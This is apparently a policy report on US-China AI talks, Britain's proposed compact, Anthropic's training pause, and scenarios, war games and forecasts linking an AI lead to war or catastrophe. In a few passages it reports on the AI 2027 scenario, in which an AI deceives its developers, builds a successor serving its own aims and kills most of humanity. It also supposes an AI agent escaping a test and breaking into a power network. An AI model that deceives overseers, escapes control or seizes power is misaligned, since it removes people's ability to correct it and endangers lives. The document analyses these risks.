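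### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). At a summit in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to new talks. These took place in September and were the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

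When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't necessarily mean the talks will focus on superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to work faster on military crisis communications.

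The channel could help keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might think the break-in was deliberate, and American officials could call quickly to explain. But according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The American government also might not know about the escape until the company reported it.

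Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what the talks decide.

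Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the September talks, told CNBC that the leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

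Neither government put the military agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's November report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work. By comparison, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its written account.

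Even a written version of Bessent's words would not define a "major" military action or require the person involved in a decision to check it properly. A person can be involved without doing so, as happened before American forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship. A rule requiring someone to check the original evidence before an attack would do more, but it would slow down both armies, and each would want proof that the other was obeying it.

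### The warning in *Qiushi*

China's position on the dangers of AI is changing in more than one direction. In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks of AI, including the threat to the country's political system. Beijing still rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about AI turning on humanity than about people using it to tear society apart.

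In mid-November, four days before Trump's remarks about guardrails, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about a threat to human existence in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

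The warning matters because shared danger restrains rivals only if both recognise it. Root's finding that such dangers could make cooperation rational depends on the same condition. But the warning may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the journal did not call for slower development. The Chinese term it used can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence. Chinese companies are moving towards AI that improves itself. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to train itself entirely. From what he has read, jacquesthibs thinks these companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence, which would help to explain why they seem less worried about losing control.

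The two governments already share some fears, especially about criminals and terrorists using AI. An agreement on those would be easier to reach than one on slowing down, because neither side would have to give up its position in the race. It would not reduce either side's fear that the other will gain a decisive lead, but officials who had worked together on it would know whom to contact about other problems.

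### Britain's compact and Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

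The G20 is a sensible place to negotiate the compact, because it includes both the United States and China. Independent checks and a duty to disclose incidents would also fill some of the gaps in the agreement between those two countries. But the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its decisions, so the compact may include only what every member already accepts. The timing is also tight. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could replace the best human AI researchers in the same year Britain is trying to get the compact signed.

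Companies can act sooner than governments. Also on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and its methods for keeping AI under control. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. This directly delays the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, but only by two weeks per model.

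Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The delay may be more useful for giving Anthropic time to improve security. Six weeks is long enough to fix some known security problems, and a model that nobody can steal would protect more of the American lead than three days of extra progress.

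A pause could postpone dangerous AI much longer if all the leading developers joined it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both said they agreed with Amodei's original call to pace the frontier. If OpenAI and xAI also delayed their next models, American companies would lose less ground to each other by waiting, but they would still have to consider the Chinese developers a few months behind them. China's government has rejected calls to slow down, and no one yet has a tested way to check whether a Chinese or American company has stopped.

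## What scenarios, exercises and forecasts show

Researchers have tried to assess the whole path from a lead in AI to war or catastrophe by writing detailed scenarios, putting officials in simulated crises, modelling how states would behave and asking people for probabilities. Only the last method produces numbers, which range from almost zero to more likely than not.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

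The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, and its staff find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with DeepCent only about two months behind.

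In the "race" ending, the committee decides to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and people come to depend on it. Both countries use AI to build enormous arsenals. In 2029 they sign a peace deal that is really a bargain between their AI systems, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the memory that Agent-4's copies share so they can't easily coordinate. It also brings in outside experts, who discover what Agent-4 has been doing. OpenBrain then replaces Agent-4 with more transparent models that are less capable at first. To stay ahead of China, the American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of weaker American companies. The story ends with a federal world government.

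The United States and China don't fight a major war in either ending of *AI 2027*, but the threat of war gives people a reason to hurry, first by keeping Agent-4 running and later by letting AI build weapons. The scenario is much more a warning about loss of control than a forecast of war.

The scenario's two endings also aren't necessarily equally likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then added the other to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it had twenty independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all twenty came true would be about 12%.

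Some of its forecasts have done well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by one of the scenario's co-authors, credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That is a reason to take the group seriously on technology, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what a president would do in a crisis.

AI Futures Project has changed its scenario's assumptions as well as its dates. *AI 2027* placed other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which AI Futures Project published in early 2026, gave OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. It also dropped the assumption that OpenBrain would simply shut Agent-4 down after discovering its real aims. Both changes make the slowdown ending harder to reach. A company with a one-month lead that paused for three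 months to investigate would fall two months behind its competitors, so the committee would have to pause all three companies.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test how people might handle such a decision. Participants play the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis, according to RAND's report on its Robot Insurgency scenario. Girven reports that when RAND published its first results in October 2025, it had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. They played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to about thirteen people per two-hour session. RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations.

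*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the first results, which came from six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then announces that its AI has passed the company's own threshold for AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

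The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also debated what was holding American companies back and often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed it would bring a first-mover advantage thought there was little time and wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

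This disagreement would be hard to settle during a real crisis. AI that can do most office work as well as skilled people would be very valuable, but it would not automatically disarm a nuclear power. An adviser who hears "AGI" and imagines superintelligence may recommend emergency measures, while a colleague who has read the same intelligence report recommends waiting. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

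The exercises can't establish how likely such a crisis is, because every session starts with one. Girven says their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. All the players in Two Moonshots are American, so the exercise can't test whether the other side would misunderstand their actions.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams, which Swaine helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Without a Chinese team, the organisers could have recorded the same moves as a success.

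RAND has also used the method for disasters other than war. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus.

### A model with three outcomes

Alex Amadori and colleagues leave out most of this detail. Their 2025 model, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, rests on the claim that access to AI overwhelmingly determines which states are powerful once progress is fast. They assume that countries don't coordinate to prevent dangerous AI, and that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research. A race between superpowers then has three possible outcomes:

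- One side gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- People lose control of AI, which leads to extinction or a permanent loss of human power.
- A state that is falling behind attacks first, and the superpowers fight a highly destructive war.

If AI progress is very predictable, or the leader's programme is very visible, the weaker side eventually realises that it must act now or lose everything, and it probably starts a war. If it doesn't realise this in time, the race continues to one of the other two outcomes.

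This only partly conflicts with Sarah Kreps's expectation that visible progress will prevent miscalculation, because Amadori and colleagues leave out the agreements that rivals might reach with good information. Visibility could well be dangerous when rivals have no prospect of a deal.

In the model, prospects are especially bleak for countries such as Britain or Japan, which have little chance of winning the race or of stopping it alone. They could ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy that Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the superpower finishes first, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war. If each of these had an even chance, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even if it succeeded, the smaller country would have no protection against its ally.

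These conclusions follow largely from the assumptions. A leader's advantage can shrink if rivals steal its models or if progress levels off, and it is not decisive if a nuclear deterrent survives. Since the model excludes cooperation, it can't be evidence that cooperation will fail. One of eight futures that RAND described in 2025 is more cooperative. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction frightens the world into halting AGI development.

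Amadori and colleagues think the future is harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research, because many other factors then matter again. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence or concentrate power in a few hands.

### Published probabilities

Hardly anyone has published a probability for a great-power war caused by AI. Delaney comes close. His estimates imply a 17% chance that China seriously sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. But that confrontation could stop short of a general war, and the figure leaves out wars that start in other ways.

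Most published figures cover AI catastrophe and nuclear catastrophe separately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the likelihood of various dangers up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The table gives the median answers.

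| Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 | 8% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 | 4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
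| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |

One person couldn't consistently hold both estimates in the last two rows. Extinction because people can't control AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But different researchers answered the two questions, and the more specific wording probably brought a vivid danger to mind. If a few extra words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

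In a survey that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published in early 2025, about 40% of the strategists who answered expected another world war by 2035. That figure is the share who said yes, not their estimate of its probability, and the question covered war from any cause.

Forecasters might disagree about what counts as a great-power war. For example, the Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* includes a scenario called World@War, in which AI eventually fights wars in cyberspace rather than on a physical battlefield.

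The 2022 tournament paid people to persuade each other, but months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between superforecasters and specialists about AI. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists' smaller error is a reason to give their higher estimates of AI risk a little more weight, but a forecast about mathematics is a poor test of judgement about extinction.

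*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses such an estimate, a 15% chance of catastrophe based on expert surveys, in arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Why the estimates differ so much

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger from power-seeking AI into six claims, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers then gave their own estimates, including 0.00002% from David Thorstad, who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and more than 77% from Nate Soares of MIRI.

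People who disagree moderately about the probability of each step on a path to war can disagree enormously about the whole path, because the probabilities are multiplied. The path described earlier has five conditions: a lead grows fast, rivals notice it, they believe it will be decisive, an attack follows, and the conflict escalates. The table shows the probability of war by this path if each condition is equally likely once the earlier ones have been met.

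| Probability of each condition | Probability of war |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 33% |

If one person gives each condition a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.6, their estimates differ by a factor of three for any one condition, but by a factor of about 240 for war. Both people could be reasonable. They might have different expectations about what kind of technology AI will be, which would make one person's estimate higher for every condition.

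The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides opinion about AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped, the "normal technology" camp compares it to steam or electricity, and the "autonomous power" camp expects systems that may escape human control. Someone in the last camp will probably think that a lead is likely to grow quickly and that rivals are likely to fear it.

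For the same reason, the conditions are not independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, each of the five conditions has a 0.9 chance, and if it is slow, each has a 0.1 chance. The average for each is 0.5, and multiplying five averages gives about 3%. But the correct answer is about 30%, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together:

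0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295.

Once the first condition holds, progress is probably fast, so the probability of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A forecaster who keeps using 0.5 at every step ignores what the earlier steps would have revealed about the speed of progress.

Dependence can also lower the risk. A secret project may gain a large lead because rivals haven't noticed it. Suppose secret and open projects are equally common. A secret project has a 90% chance of gaining a large lead and a 10% chance of being noticed, and for an open project the chances are reversed. Multiplying the averages, 50% each, gives a 25% chance of a large lead that rivals notice, but the actual chance is 9% for either kind of project.

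Soares objected to Carlsmith's method partly because a long list of conditions tends to lower the final estimate. People may hesitate to put any single step above 90%, and they may forget other routes to the same disaster. If the five-step path has a 3% chance of leading to war and an independent false alarm has a 5% chance of causing one, the total chance of war is about 8%. But estimating without a list can also mislead, because a vivid story can make an unlikely path seem probable.

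Historical outcomes rarely settle whose forecast was right. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseen happened, humanity would be extinct, have fallen back into barbarism or live under a single government. *Pause at least after unipolarity*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that Russell was about 90% confident, and puts the real chance of nuclear war or something close to world government at about 50%. The world avoided all of Russell's outcomes. That was five times as likely if their probability was 50% as if it was 90%, but less than twice as likely if it was 10% as if it was 50%.

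### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect the risk of war if leaders believe it. Mazarr warns that a state might attack merely because it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller also say the danger of an all-out race comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

Suppose a declining state's leaders put the chance of a sudden shift in power at 15%, then raise their estimate to 20% after reading a respected forecast. The new estimate is above the 17% threshold in the earlier example based on Fearon's model, so an attack would seem worthwhile. If they attacked, the forecasters might appear to have been right about the danger.

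Leaders pay attention to this kind of work. The American vice president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* says that it aims for accuracy and does not recommend anything, but a reader in government could still take it as a reason to race or to slow down.

A frightening story can make leaders more careful. In October 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He was already worried about nuclear war, so nobody can say how much the film contributed to his later arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union. If a warning does prevent a war, it will look exaggerated afterwards because the war never happened.

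*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), also by Amadori and colleagues, describes disagreement about AI's future as a danger. Some governments may treat AI as a contest they must win while others expect something much more ordinary, and each may be unprepared for how the other behaves. Once events show who was right, there may be too little time or goodwill left for an agreement.

The AI Futures Project has since tried openly to influence events. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario called Plan A that it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries advancing slowly. A government can compare the two dates to see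 what joint action might change, but only one date can ever be checked, because the governments will either act together or not.
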